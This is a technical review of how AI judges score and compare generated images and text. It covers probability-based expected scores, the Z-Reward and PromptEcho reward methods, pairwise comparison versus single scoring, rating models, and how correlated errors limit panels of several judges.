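Suppose a judge gives one image probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 for scores of 6, 7 and 8. The expected score is 0.6 + 4.2 + 2.4 = 7.2. For a second image, the probabilities are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, and the expected score is 1.8 + 4.2 + 0.8 = 6.8. If the judge writes the most likely score, both images get a 7, although the first has the higher expected score.

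Many models write "10" as two tokens, "1" and then "0". On a 1-to-10 scale, the probability of "1" as the first token therefore combines the probabilities of the worst and best scores. A scale with one token per score avoids this problem.

Wang and colleagues compared expected scores with most likely scores for four text judges, which scored answers one at a time and in pairs, with and without written reasoning. Expected scores were more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. When the judges scored answers one at a time without reasoning, using expected scores raised accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama-3.1-8B.

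Almost all of this gain came from ties. When GPT-4o's most likely scores were tied, its expected scores picked the better answer 72% of the time, while a tie receives 50% credit. Multiplying this 22-point difference by the 17% tie rate gives 3.7 of the 4.0 points gained. For Llama, the same calculation gives 6.7 of the 7.1 points. The judges' score probabilities therefore often favored the better answer even when their written scores were tied.

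Written reasoning removes some of this information. When GPT-4o explained itself before scoring, the standard deviation of its score probabilities fell from about 0.8 to 0.3 points on the nine-point scale. Once the model has written an argument, that argument mostly determines the score, and the uncertainty lies in which argument it writes. Across the four judges, leaving out the reasoning raised the accuracy of expected scores by 6.5 points on average and that of most likely scores by 1.4. The smaller models account for nearly all the improvement in the accuracy of expected scores, while GPT-4o gained only 0.6 points.

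### From Q-Align to Z-Reward

Reading a visual judge's score from its probabilities goes back at least to Q-Align, a 2023 method for rating image quality. It converts numerical ratings into a few verbal levels, each of which the model can name with a token, and computes a continuous score from the levels' probabilities. FLEUR, a 2024 caption metric, applies a similar idea to the digits of a written score.

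These methods improve how testers read a score, but training can still teach a judge to concentrate its probability on a single level. Suppose five people rate one image 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5, and another 4, 4, 4, 5 and 5. The averages are 4.0 and 4.4, so if a developer rounds them to the nearest level, both images get the training label 4. DeQA, a method from 2025, uses soft labels, which spread the target over several levels. Soft labels computed directly from these ratings would put 20% on 3, 60% on 4 and 20% on 5 for the first image, and 60% on 4 and 40% on 5 for the second. However, such labels require several human ratings of every image.

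*Z-Reward* (Jin, Cai et al., 2026) avoids this cost by having a large model learn the distribution from single ratings and then pass it on to a small one. Annotators rated generated images from 1 to 5 in half-point steps on four criteria (prompt following, realism, aesthetics and physical plausibility). They also compared images made from the same prompt and moved a rating by half a point when two images at the same level differed visibly.

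The large model, called the teacher, has 27 billion parameters. It reasons in writing about an image and then gives probabilities over the scores. Part of its training reward depends on how close the expected score μ is to the human score ŝ:

$$r = 1 - \frac{|\mu - \hat{s}|}{S_{\max} - S_{\min}}$$

An expected score of 3.6 for an image that people rated 4 gets a reward of 1 − 0.4/4 = 0.9. A second part of the reward applies the same calculation to the gap between the scores of two images for the same prompt, which directly counters compression. If people gave two images 3 and 4.5 and the teacher gives them 3.9 and 4.1, the order is right, but the gap is 1.3 points too small, which lowers the reward. Many training methods for pairs only push the better image's score higher, with no target for the size of the gap. Jin and colleagues also train the teacher's probabilities directly on the human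 ratings.

The student, a small model with 9 billion parameters, learns to output the teacher's probabilities without writing any reasoning. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's. If the teacher gives a probability of 0.6 to a score of 3.5 and 0.3 to a score of 4, training penalises the student for ignoring the 4, whereas training on the label 3.5 alone would teach the student to ignore it. The student isn't given the teacher's argument, so over many examples it should learn something like an average over the arguments the teacher might write. This may restore some of the uncertainty that reasoning removes.

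The table compares versions of the two models on held-out images. Agreement is the share of same-prompt image pairs in which the judge gave the higher expected score to the image that people scored higher.

| Judge | Written reasoning | Agreement with people | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27B, untrained | No | 74.4% | 0.63 |
| 27B, fine-tuned on scores | No | 81.4% | 0.65 |
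| 27B teacher | Yes | 89.6% | 0.76 |
| 9B, untrained | No | 65.6% | 0.34 |
| 9B, fine-tuned on scores | No | 74.6% | 0.53 |
| 9B, trained like the teacher | Yes | 84.0% | 0.63 |
| 9B student | No | 88.6% | 0.74 |

The student nearly matches the teacher and outperforms a 9B model trained to imitate the teacher's reasoning. That model agreed with people on 83.1% of pairs. The student generates one token per score, while a 9B model that reasons generates about 750, so the student uses little enough compute to score the very large numbers of images that training requires.

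These results don't show how much of the student's success comes from learning a whole distribution, because the student also learned from a much stronger model, while the fine-tuned 9B model learned only from human scores. To separate the two effects, Jin and colleagues would need a second student trained only on the teacher's most likely score. The test images are also internal to Alibaba and labeled with the same rubric as the training data, so the judge may agree less with people who have other standards.

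Jin and colleagues isolated the effect of the expected score in a separate experiment at an earlier stage, when training the teacher. They based the reward on either the written score or the expected score and kept everything else the same. The expected score produced a better judge under both training methods they tried. They explain that outputs with expected scores of 3.8 and 4.2 can both end in a written 4, so a reward based on the written score treats them as equally good.

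Most of the remaining errors are on close pairs. When people scored two candidates more than half a point apart, the teacher's preferences matched theirs 98.9% of the time, and even the untrained 27B model's matched 95.4% of the time. Better readouts and training therefore matter most when candidates are similar, as they usually are when a generator makes several images from one prompt.

### Scoring an image by the likelihood of its prompt

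PromptEcho replaces the rating scale with a likelihood. It gives a multimodal model the generated image and a request to describe it in detail, then calculates how likely the model would be to write the original prompt as its description. If the image matches the prompt, the prompt should be a likely description of it.

For a prompt c with |c| tokens, an image x and the request q, the reward is the average log probability of the prompt's tokens:

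$$R(x, c) = \frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{t=1}^{|c|} \log p(c_t \mid c_{<t}, x, q)$$

Here c_t is the t-th token and c_{<t} is all the tokens before it. If the prompt is "a red bicycle" and each word is one token, the model might give the words probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 for an image of a red bicycle, which makes the reward −0.14. If the bicycle is blue, the probability of "red" might drop to 0.2, and the reward would fall to −0.61. The model generates no text, so there is no random sampling, and two different images will almost never get exactly the same reward.

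Liu and colleagues compared this prompt-likelihood reward with written scores from the same model, Qwen3-VL-32B. They used each to train Z-Image, an image generator, and tested the results on 2,000 long prompts. Gemini 3 Flash compared images from each trained version with images from the original generator, in random order. The version trained on prompt likelihood won 61.5% of the comparisons and lost 34.7%, a net lead of 26.8 points. The version trained on written scores won 28.0% and lost 31.3%, a net loss of 3.3 points. The other 40.8% were ties, as one would expect if the written scores had given the generator little to learn from.

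Three public benchmarks of prompt following gave a similar picture. One of them, TIIFBench, has short and long versions of its prompts.

| Benchmark | Original Z-Image | Trained on written scores | Trained on prompt likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| DPG-Bench | 86.90 | 86.86 | 87.92 |
| TIIFBench, short prompts | 84.91 | 82.40 | 88.50 |
| TIIFBench, long prompts | 83.16 | 84.64 | 88.94 |

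Liu and colleagues attribute the failure of written scores mainly to ties. That is plausible, but the two rewards differ in more than their resolution. Written scores also vary with random sampling, and they depend on how well the model assesses an image, whereas the likelihood depends on how well it describes one. Training a third generator on expected scores from the same model would show how much of the 30-point difference comes from resolution alone.

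The setup also suits the likelihood reward, because Qwen3-VL-32B wrote the training prompts in reply to the same request that the reward uses. Each prompt describes a real image in several hundred words. The 2,000 test prompts come from the same source, so the improvement on the public benchmarks, whose prompts are quite different, is stronger evidence that the method works more widely. Using a smaller, 8-billion-parameter version of the judge still produced a net lead of 18.3 points on the long prompts.

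Prompt likelihood measures how well an image matches its prompt, so an ugly image can still score well. Liu and colleagues expect the reward to be weak on fine details of photographic aesthetics and on subtle errors in rendered text. The reward also has no direct penalty for objects the prompt doesn't mention. In a long prompt, each detail has little effect on the reward. The wrong colour in the bicycle example lowers the reward by 0.46 when the prompt has three tokens, but by only about 0.005 when it has 300.

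### Limits of finer scores

Expected scores and prompt likelihoods both require the model's token probabilities, which a provider may not make available. A tester can approximate an expected score by sampling the judge's answer repeatedly and averaging, but this takes many queries. For the two images with expected scores of 7.2 and 6.8, single answers have a standard deviation of 0.6, so getting the order right 95% of the time would take about 13 queries per image. Sampling can't be used in a similar way to estimate the likelihood of a 300-word prompt, because the judge will practically never write exactly those words.

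The probabilities may also be badly calibrated, meaning that scores the judge gives a 30% probability are appropriate much more or less often than that. If the judge is equally overconfident on every image, its ranking may be unaffected, but if it is more overconfident about some kinds of image than others, for example because it has seen many more photographs than diagrams, expected scores can put the wrong candidate first.

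Finer scores also aren't necessarily more accurate. In 28 of the 120 comparisons by Wang and colleagues, the expected score did no better than the most likely score. Even where it helped most, it ranked the worse answer higher in roughly 30% of the pairs it didn't leave tied. A tie at least shows that the judge found no clear difference. Expected scores of 7.02 and 7.01 hide this, and a training algorithm will treat the first answer as better unless the developer sets a minimum gap.

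Better ranking within a prompt doesn't guarantee better scores overall. Jin and colleagues also trained their 9B model with an existing method called RewardDance. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, RewardDance raised agreement on same-prompt pairs from 74.6% to 78.2% but lowered the rank correlation with human scores across the whole test set from 0.49 to 0.43. The resulting judge would be better than the fine-tuned one for picking the best of several images for one prompt, but worse for deciding which images in a large collection meet a fixed standard.

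Finer readouts leave systematic bias in place too, and may register a small bias that rounding would have hidden.

Anchored rubrics address the problem by telling the judge what each score means. The annotators for Z-Reward had 15 to 20 example images for every level of every criterion. Jin and colleagues estimate that including 15 images per level in a query would take more than 300,000 tokens for the images alone, so a judge usually gets only a written description. Stable-Layers had written anchors for the top and bottom of each scale, but its scores were still compressed.

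A rubric can help only if the judge detects what the rubric describes. Huang and colleagues came close to testing this by restoring edited regions partly or completely to their original appearance and asking each model whether the change had affected the edit. Gemini-3.5-flash detected the damage in 46 of 93 cases at 25% restoration, 69 at 50% and 88 at 100%. GPT-4o-mini detected it in 7, 9 and 3 cases, though it caught 83 of 93 when they blurred the region instead. A model that misses a completely undone edit will probably give it a similar score to a successful one, however carefully the rubric defines each level. Before refining the rubric, developers could run a graded test like this on any scoring judge and check that its average score falls at each step.

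## Scoring one output at a time or comparing two

A developer who finds a judge's scores too coarse or too noisy can have it compare two outputs instead. In most recent tests, judges agree with people more often when comparing than when scoring, but comparisons take more queries and introduce position bias. The gain in agreement varies widely between judges, and part of it comes from how testers count tied scores.

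### Agreement with people

GenArena provides the broadest test on visual tasks. Before building the leaderboard, Li and colleagues had four open models judge the same human-labelled pairs in both formats. For scoring, a model rated the two candidates separately and was counted as correct if the one people preferred got the higher score. For comparing, the model saw both candidates and had to name a winner. Each cell gives the accuracy for scoring, then for comparing.

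| Judge | Image generation (GenAI-Bench) | Image editing (GenAI-Bench) | Image editing (EditScore-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 49.1%, 60.5% | 73.4%, 83.9% | 58.3%, 83.7% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 48.2%, 54.7% | 73.2%, 81.3% | 68.3%, 87.2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 50.7%, 61.9% | 66.4%, 83.1% | 53.4%, 75.0% |
| UnifiedReward | 64.2%, 67.0% | 81.5%, 82.5% | 75.0%, 73.3% |

Comparing also did better in all five video tests, bringing its total to 16 of 17 cases. The exception was UnifiedReward on EditScore-Bench, which got 75.0% when scoring and 73.3% when comparing. UnifiedReward is here a version of Qwen3-VL-8B with extra training as a judge. It was much better at scoring than the ordinary Qwen3-VL-8B, which got 58.3%, but worse at comparing, where the ordinary model got 83.7%. A developer who has already trained a judge to score may therefore gain little by switching to comparison.

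Ties explain a good part of the largest gain from comparing. Qwen3-VL-8B scored the better edit higher in 58.3% of EditScore-Bench pairs, lower in 18.2%, and the same in the other 23.5%. Li and colleagues count these ties as errors. If each tie got half credit, the average result of guessing at random, scoring would reach 70% accuracy, and the advantage of comparing would shrink from 25 points to 14. Expected scores would probably break many of the ties correctly, so they would be a fairer baseline for comparisons than written scores.

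Li and colleagues conclude that comparing two outputs lets open models outperform the best proprietary ones. GLM's 87.2% when comparing is well above GPT-5's 75.5%, but GPT-5 was scoring one output at a time. Comparing helped nearly every model in the table, so it might help GPT-5 as well.

Li and colleagues also ranked seven image editors in both formats. The rank correlation with LMArena, a leaderboard based on people's votes, was 0.36 for scores and 0.86 for comparisons. However, the two formats used different judges. GPT-4.1 gave the scores, most of which were taken from other teams' papers, and Qwen3-VL-8B made the comparisons. With only seven editors, a few changes of rank would also change the correlation a lot. The result shows that a small open judge can produce a ranking close to the human one, but not how much of the improvement comes from the format.

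GenArena's final judge, the compressed Qwen3-VL-32B, produced rankings that correlated with LMArena's at 0.87 for basic edits, 0.80 for edits that require reasoning and 0.50 for combining several pictures. Li and colleagues attribute the 0.50 correlation to LMArena's simpler prompts. On a separate set of human preferences, accuracy at comparing two outputs rose from 60.9% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL to 63.6% for the 8B and 67.6% for the 32B. The 8B judge scored 20 points lower on this set than on EditScore-Bench, so the choice of test pairs affected accuracy more than the judge's size did.

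Stronger models gained less from comparing in a study of another task. *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026) had GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.5-Flash judge 4,897 screenshots on arousal, dominance and valence (how pleasant the feeling is). The judges either rated each screenshot from 1 to 7 or compared screenshots. The study measured how often they put two screenshots in the same order as the human ratings did. Comparing raised agreement by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points in five of the six combinations of judge and dimension. For Gemini on valence, both formats reached 76.5%, and scoring was ahead by a negligible 0.05 percentage points on pairs that people had rated one point apart.

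Scoring one output at a time can also be more accurate than comparing two, at least on text. Wang and colleagues tested expected scores with four text judges and also had the judges compare answers in both orders. The table gives each judge's accuracy on RewardBench in each format, based on its probabilities. For each format, it shows the better result from judging with or without written reasoning.

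| Text judge | Scoring | Comparing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.0% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 74.2% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 75.2% | 69.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 72.1% | 63.9% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two outputs requires a more capable judge, because the judge has to use more context. Size can't be the whole explanation, since GenArena's judges are about as small as the three that did better at scoring. Ties can't be the whole explanation either, because Llama still did better at scoring when the researchers used only its most likely verdicts and gave half credit for ties. GenArena's judges are newer, and they judged images and videos, so either difference could matter.

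People also agree with each other more when they compare. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five annotators judged the aesthetics of the same 612 pairs of images in both formats. At least four annotators agreed on 65.6% of pairs when comparing directly, and on 52.7% when their ratings were converted into wins, losses and ties. This may give comparing an advantage in tests of judges where the human labels are preferences between two candidates, because a judge that compares is doing the same task as the people it has to match. In the screenshot study, the human labels were ratings and comparing gained less, which fits this explanation but is far from proof of it.

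### Consistency across repeats

Comparing was also steadier in GenArena's tests. Li and colleagues ran Qwen3-VL-8B five times on every pair and converted its scores into a win for one candidate or a tie, so that small changes in score counted only if they changed the outcome. They measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where D_o is how often the runs disagreed and D_e is how often they would disagree by chance. Across four benchmarks, alpha ranged from 0.52 to 0.73 for scoring and from 0.66 to 0.86 for comparing.

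On EditScore-Bench, the values were 0.58 for scoring and 0.71 for comparing. If each candidate in a pair won about equally often, and scores tied at the rate given above, two runs would disagree on about 28% of pairs when scoring and 15% when comparing. Some of the scoring disagreements are only between a win and a tie.

These runs repeated identical queries, so they couldn't detect position bias. In EditJudgeBias, the larger Qwen3-VL-32B was very consistent when queries were repeated but reversed nearly half its verdicts when the order of the two outputs was swapped. Scoring one output at a time involves no order to swap, so a fair test of consistency would compare how often scores stay the same on repeated queries with how often pairwise verdicts stay the same after a swap.

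### Number of queries

Even for a group of eight images, comparing every pair takes several times as many queries as scoring.

| Method | Queries for G images | Queries for 8 images |
|---|---|---|
| Score each image once | G | 8 |
| Compare every pair in one order | G(G − 1)/2 | 28 |
| Compare every pair in both orders | G(G − 1) | 56 |
| Knockout tournament in one order | G − 1 | 7 |

Scoring both outputs in a pair takes two queries, and so does comparing them in both orders. Benchmarks made up of pairs therefore don't show the difference in query count that appears with more candidates. Each comparison also includes more images than a scoring query. When the candidates are edits, the judge needs the original too, so scoring eight edits means reading 16 images, while comparing every pair in both orders means reading 168.

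A developer could instead use the 56 queries to score each of the eight images seven times. Averaging each image's seven scores would reduce the noise by a factor of about 2.6, if the noise is independent. A fair test on groups of images would give both formats the same number of queries.

A knockout tournament needs few comparisons, but it picks a winner without ranking the other images, and one mistake can eliminate the best image. If the judge is right in 84% of comparisons, the best of eight images wins all three rounds only 59% of the time.

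### Win rates and ratings

The simplest way to turn a set of comparisons into a number for each candidate is to compute its win rate. Suppose a judge compares three image generators, A, B and C, on 30 prompts per pair. A beats B by 20 to 10, B beats C by 20 to 10, and A beats C by 24 to 6. The win rates are then 44/60, or 73%, for A, 50% for B and 27% for C.

GenArena's rating formula is a form of the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each candidate a strength s and assumes that

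$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j}$$

Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 for A, B and C fit the example exactly, since they predict that A beats B 67% of the time, B beats C 67% of the time and A beats C 80% of the time. GenArena's ratings are these strengths on the Elo scale, R = 400 log₁₀ s, so doubling a candidate's strength adds about 120 points. If B's rating is 0, A's is about 120 and C's is about −120.

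Ratings are most useful when some pairs are missing. If A is never compared with C, its win rate drops from 73% to 67% because C is its easiest opponent. The fitted ratings don't change, and they still predict that A would beat C 80% of the time.

DynT2I-Eval, which chooses its matches as it goes, also tracks how uncertain each rating is. Wang and colleagues rank generators by their rating minus three times its uncertainty, which keeps a generator from ranking first after a few lucky wins. SDXL-Base, a late addition, had a rating of 246.5 for how well its images matched their prompts and an uncertainty of 98.2, so its leaderboard score was −48.

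Ratings work badly for a handful of images compared once each. An image that wins every comparison has no finite Bradley–Terry rating, because a higher rating always fits its record better, whereas a win rate stays between 0 and 100%.

### Lost margins and cycles

A comparison doesn't record how much better the winner is. Three images that deserve scores of 6.9, 7.0 and 7.1 get win rates of 0%, 50% and 100% when a perfectly accurate judge compares them with each other, the same as three that deserve 2, 5 and 9. Ratings computed from comparisons over many prompts recover some of this information, but only because close contests produce mixed results. A generator that is always slightly better has the same perfect record as one that is always far better. Comparisons also can't show whether the candidates are good, since the best of eight edits wins even if all eight are ruined.

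Scores always put candidates in a consistent order, apart from ties, but comparisons can form a cycle. Suppose a judge chooses whichever edit is better on at least two of three criteria:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the instruction | A | B | C |
| Visual quality | B | C | A |
| Preserving the background | C | A | B |

Suppose a judge compares three outputs in pairs on three criteria and prefers the one that wins on two of them. A beats B on the first and third criteria, B beats C on the first and second, and C beats A on the second and third. Each verdict is reasonable, but no ranking is consistent with all three.

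Noise also produces cycles. If a judge picks at random between the two images in every pair, any three images have a 25% chance of forming a cycle. Eight images contain 56 groups of three, so about 14 would be cycles. However, a lack of cycles doesn't show that a judge is accurate. If a script always shows the image with the lower file number first, a judge that always picks the first image ranks the images by file number without any cycles.

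Ratings computed from pairwise comparisons hide cycles in a judge's preferences. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 20 to 10, all three have a 50% win rate and the same rating. The rating model then predicts an even contest for every pair, although the judge favoured one side two to one in each. No published study appears to report how often multimodal judges produce cycles, though anyone who has compared every pair in a group could count them without further queries.

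### Irrelevant cues in each format

The table shows how six EditJudgeBias cues affect scores and comparisons. Each judge's score change is the sum of the average changes that Huang and colleagues report in the three ratings that make up the 30-point total. The table gives the range across the five main judges.

| Cue | Change in total score | Effect on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Sticker | −3.7 to −1.9 | Tends to count against the image |
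| Band of text | −2.7 to −0.9 | Tends to count against the image |
| Watermark | −0.9 to +0.1 | Little |
| Warm filter | −0.3 to 0.0 | Little |
| Extra saturation | −0.2 to +0.1 | Little |
| Made-up majority opinion | +0.9 to +1.6 | Helps the favoured image under all five judges |

The watermark lowered the total by about 0.9 points under gpt-5.5 and qwen3.5-plus and by 0.5 under gemini-3.5-flash, and barely changed it under the other two. These judges may still penalize the watermark when they compare two edits, even though it had only a weak effect on their choices. A cue changes a comparison only if its effect is larger than the gap between the candidates, and a 0.9-point penalty would rarely exceed that gap unless the edits were very close. The sticker and the band of text lowered the total more and also affected comparisons. Comparing may therefore hide a small bias when the candidates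 come from different editors, and the bias could reappear when they are near-identical outputs of one generator.

The made-up majority opinion changed the results in both formats, but the sizes of the two effects aren't comparable. The scoring prompt only praised the edit, while the comparison prompt named the image that people had supposedly preferred, which nearly gives the judge an answer.

Comparing two outputs can also reveal preferences that scores obscure. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) tested models that judge recorded speech. The judges chose the version with richer content in 57 to 85% of comparisons, but their scores showed no consistent advantage for it, and Gemini 2.5's scores tended to be higher for concise speech. On the same items, the verdicts in the two formats correlated at only 0.14 for Gemini 3.1 and 0.10 for SQ-LLM, another speech judge. If image judges behave similarly,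 developers would have to test for bias in the format they plan to use.

### Hybrid formats

DynT2I-Eval turns scores into comparisons. For aesthetics, a specialised model scores each image out of 100, and the higher-scoring image wins only if the gap is at least 3.5 points. The threshold keeps trivial differences from counting as wins, and scoring images separately takes only one query per image and avoids position bias. The method can't produce a cycle of wins, but its ties can be inconsistent. With scores of 70, 67 and 64, the first image ties with the second and the second with the third, yet the first beats the third. The threshold is also specific to this judge, since another that scored nearly every image between 68 and 71 would produce almost nothing but ties.

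For perceptual quality, the threshold depends on the noise. Wang and colleagues have the judge score each image four times, calculate the mean μ and variance v of the scores, and estimate the probability that A is better as

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{v_A + v_B}}\right)$$

leaving aside a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A result between 0.42 and 0.58 is a tie. If the means are 4.0 and 3.9 and both variances are 0.04, the probability is 64% and A wins. With variances of 0.25, it is 56%, which is a tie. The rule is cautious because it uses the variance of single scores, although the mean of four scores varies less. With the variance of the means, the probability in the second case would be 61%, and A would win.

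A signed preference keeps the size of the difference. In one version, which Wang and colleagues tested on text judges, it is the probability that the first candidate's score is higher minus the probability that it is lower. For the two images with expected scores of 7.2 and 6.8 in the example of score probabilities, the first scores higher in 45% of independent draws and lower in 13%, so the signed preference is +0.32 on a scale from −1 to 1. On RewardBench, GPT-4o was about as accurate with this method (87.8%) as when comparing expected scores (88.0%).

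A judge can also score both candidates in the same query, so that each serves as a reference for the other. *MENLO* (2025) tested this on text answers with a five-point rubric. Grading two answers together raised agreement with human preferences by up to 18.0% over grading them separately. Adding three graded examples to the separate queries helped only a little, so a second answer to the same prompt seems to have been a better reference than the examples. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, scoring both answers together raised GPT-4o's best accuracy on MT-Bench from 83.6% to 86.8% but lowered Prometheus's on RewardBench from 75.2% to 71.0%. Joint scoring also brings back position bias, since one answer has to come first.

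Another hybrid uses comparisons to train a judge that later scores one image at a time. Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Score*, first rewarded their judge according to

$$\sigma\left(\frac{s^+ - s^- - m}{\tau}\right)$$

where s⁺ and s⁻ are its scores for the better and worse image, m is a margin and τ controls how steeply the reward rises. With m = 0 and τ = 1, a gap of one point earns 0.73 and a gap of four points earns 0.98. Widening the gap always pays, so the judge pushed its scores towards the two ends of the scale, even for pairs it already ordered correctly.

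Bai and colleagues replaced this with a reward that stops growing. The judge scores each image several times, and each score for the better image gets a reward of 1 if it exceeds the worse image's average by more than the margin, and 0 otherwise. If that average is 5 and the margin is 1, scores of 6.5 and 9.5 get the same reward. The rule for the worse image mirrors this one. The judge learns to separate close candidates without being rewarded for exaggerating the difference, and after training it still needs only one query per image.

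Batch ranking takes a single query, but the judge must keep track of more material, and every candidate's position can affect the result. *LookBack* (2026) compared batch ranking with a knockout tournament, using LLaVA-1.5-7B to choose among five answers to questions about images. The tournament took four queries and raised the average benchmark result from 60.64 to 61.21. That is a small gain for four times as many queries, though it may differ for current judges because LLaVA-1.5-7B dates from 2023.

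## Combining several judges

Averaging several verdicts, whether from one judge or many, reduces errors that vary between verdicts but not errors that all the verdicts share. The benefit of a panel therefore depends heavily on how correlated its members' errors are, and adding members helps less and less.

### Shared and independent errors

Suppose k judges score the same candidates. Each judge's error has variance σ², and any two judges' errors have correlation r. The variance of their sum is made up of k variances of σ² and k(k − 1) covariances of rσ². Dividing by k² gives the variance of the mean error:

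$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{e}) = \frac{k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)r\sigma^2}{k^2} = \sigma^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{k}\right)$$

The table gives the share of a single judge's error variance that remains.

| Correlation r | 3 judges | 5 judges | 10 judges | Unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 47% | 36% | 28% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 60% | 55% | 50% |

Inverting the fraction gives the equivalent number of independent judges, k/(1 + (k − 1)r). Five judges with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones.

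Variance reflects only errors that change from candidate to candidate. If every judge takes two points off any image with a sticker on it, their average score for that image also drops by two points, however many judges there are.

The formula also assumes that the judges are equally accurate. If two judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5 and one judge's errors have a standard deviation more than about 30% larger than the other's, the plain average is worse than the better judge alone.

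### What the panel varies

Combining verdicts can reduce a bias only if something that causes the bias differs between them.

| What differs between the verdicts | Error it reduces | Error it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the same query, repeated) | Retest noise | Anything the judge consistently gets wrong |
| Order of the two candidates | Position bias | Biases tied to the candidates themselves |
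| Wording of the prompt | Reactions to particular wording | Mistakes in reading the image |
| Model family of the judge | Self-preference and family preference, if the families really differ | Tastes and mistakes common to all the families |
| Kind of evaluator, such as a judge and an image metric | Errors peculiar to either kind | Errors that both happen to make |

With a fixed number of queries, a developer has to choose between more judges and more repeats. Let the error variance have a part s that all judges share, a part j that is particular to each judge, and a part e from retest noise. If k judges each answer m times, the variance of the mean is

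$$s + \frac{j}{k} + \frac{e}{km}$$

With s = 1, j = 1 and e = 2, a single query has a variance of 4. Six queries to one judge lower it to 2.33, and one query to each of six judges lowers it to 1.5. Repeating a query is still worthwhile if the developer has only one good judge.

A single judge's verdicts from several prompts can also be combined. *Calibrating MLLM-as-a-judge via Multimodal Bayesian Prompt Ensembles* (2025) did this, weighting the prompts differently for different types of image. On two text-to-image benchmarks, the combined verdicts agreed with human judgments more than the best-known alternatives did, and the judge's confidence better predicted its accuracy.

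Some benchmarks use several judges without combining their verdicts. *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (2026) compared candidate judges' scores for 200 edits with those of four people, then assigned each criterion to the judge that matched people best. Gemini-3-Flash scores how well an edit follows the reasoning in the instruction and keeps the picture's appearance consistent, and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite scores visual plausibility. Using one judge per criterion is cheaper than combining several, but no second judge can correct an error. Google made both judges and Nano Banana Pro, one of the two editing models in the human comparison.

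### How independent judges are

The best estimates of error correlation come from text tasks. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority answer of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right on 72% of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, where fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Unanimous verdicts were right only 91% of the time.

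The best single judge matched the panel on this dataset and beat it on two others, by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%. Choosing the best judge after seeing the results gives it a slight advantage, but this is very unlikely to explain a 6.5-point gap on 1,000 items. Weighting the votes by accuracy helped little. Kohli found that standard weighting methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voting.

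Newer and more accurate judges may share even more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of text answers. The three were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Across a wider set of six leading models, errors were about as correlated between companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40), so using judges from different companies did not help much.

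Wrong reference labels could explain part of the correlation between judges' errors. If 3% of the labels are wrong and every judge answers those pairs correctly, the measured errors of three judges with 92% measured accuracy would have a correlation of about 0.36, even if their other errors were independent. Hossain and colleagues found that adding artificial label errors barely changed the correlation among ten weaker judges, but wrong labels make up a much larger share of a more accurate judge's apparent errors.

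Adding five small open models to the six leading ones made the panel more diverse, raising its effective size from 1.9 to 3.8 judges. Its majority-vote accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%, but the panel of GPT, Claude and Grok was still more accurate, at 93.3%. The small models were right only about 66% of the time, and their votes counted as much as those of the leading models.

Correlated errors also make differences between candidates look more certain than they are. In one set of 5,000 resampled comparisons, a test that counted every judge's vote as separate evidence found a significant difference in 79% of them, while a test that counted each pair of answers once found one in 52%. When testing for significance, a benchmark with 100 pairs and ten judges has 100 observations, not 1,000.

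Comparable estimates for image judges appear to be missing. In *Calibrated Ambiguity in Multimodal Language Models* (2026), four open multimodal judges guessed which picture a clue referred to, as in the card game Dixit. Any two chose the same picture 45% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, and all four agreed in 14% of the rounds in which they all voted. The judges clearly differed, but guessing can also lower agreement. Measuring error correlation would require tasks with reliable human labels.

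### A weighted panel for captions

Koyama and colleagues built a panel, Pomms, from the caption judges whose self-preference they had measured. They added judges one at a time, then set each judge's weight with a simple regression fitted to 26,382 human-rated captions from the Nebula dataset. They tested the panel on other Nebula captions and on a second dataset, Flickr8k-Expert.

The table gives the panel's results at each size. The own-output score is Philautia-Eval's measure of self-preference. Agreement with people is Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, multiplied by 100.

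| Judge or panel | Own-output score | Agreement, Nebula | Agreement, Flickr8k-Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 1.08 | 56.1 | 61.5 |
| GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 | 1.31 | 56.4 | 61.5 |
| + Eagle2 | 0.45 | 56.6 | 62.7 |
| + LLaVA-OneVision | −0.19 | 56.6 | 60.6 |
| + DeepSeek-VL2 | 0.15 | 56.4 | 59.0 |
| + Qwen2.5-VL | 0.52 | 57.0 | 59.6 |
| + Phi-3.5-Vision | 0.42 | 57.0 | 59.6 |

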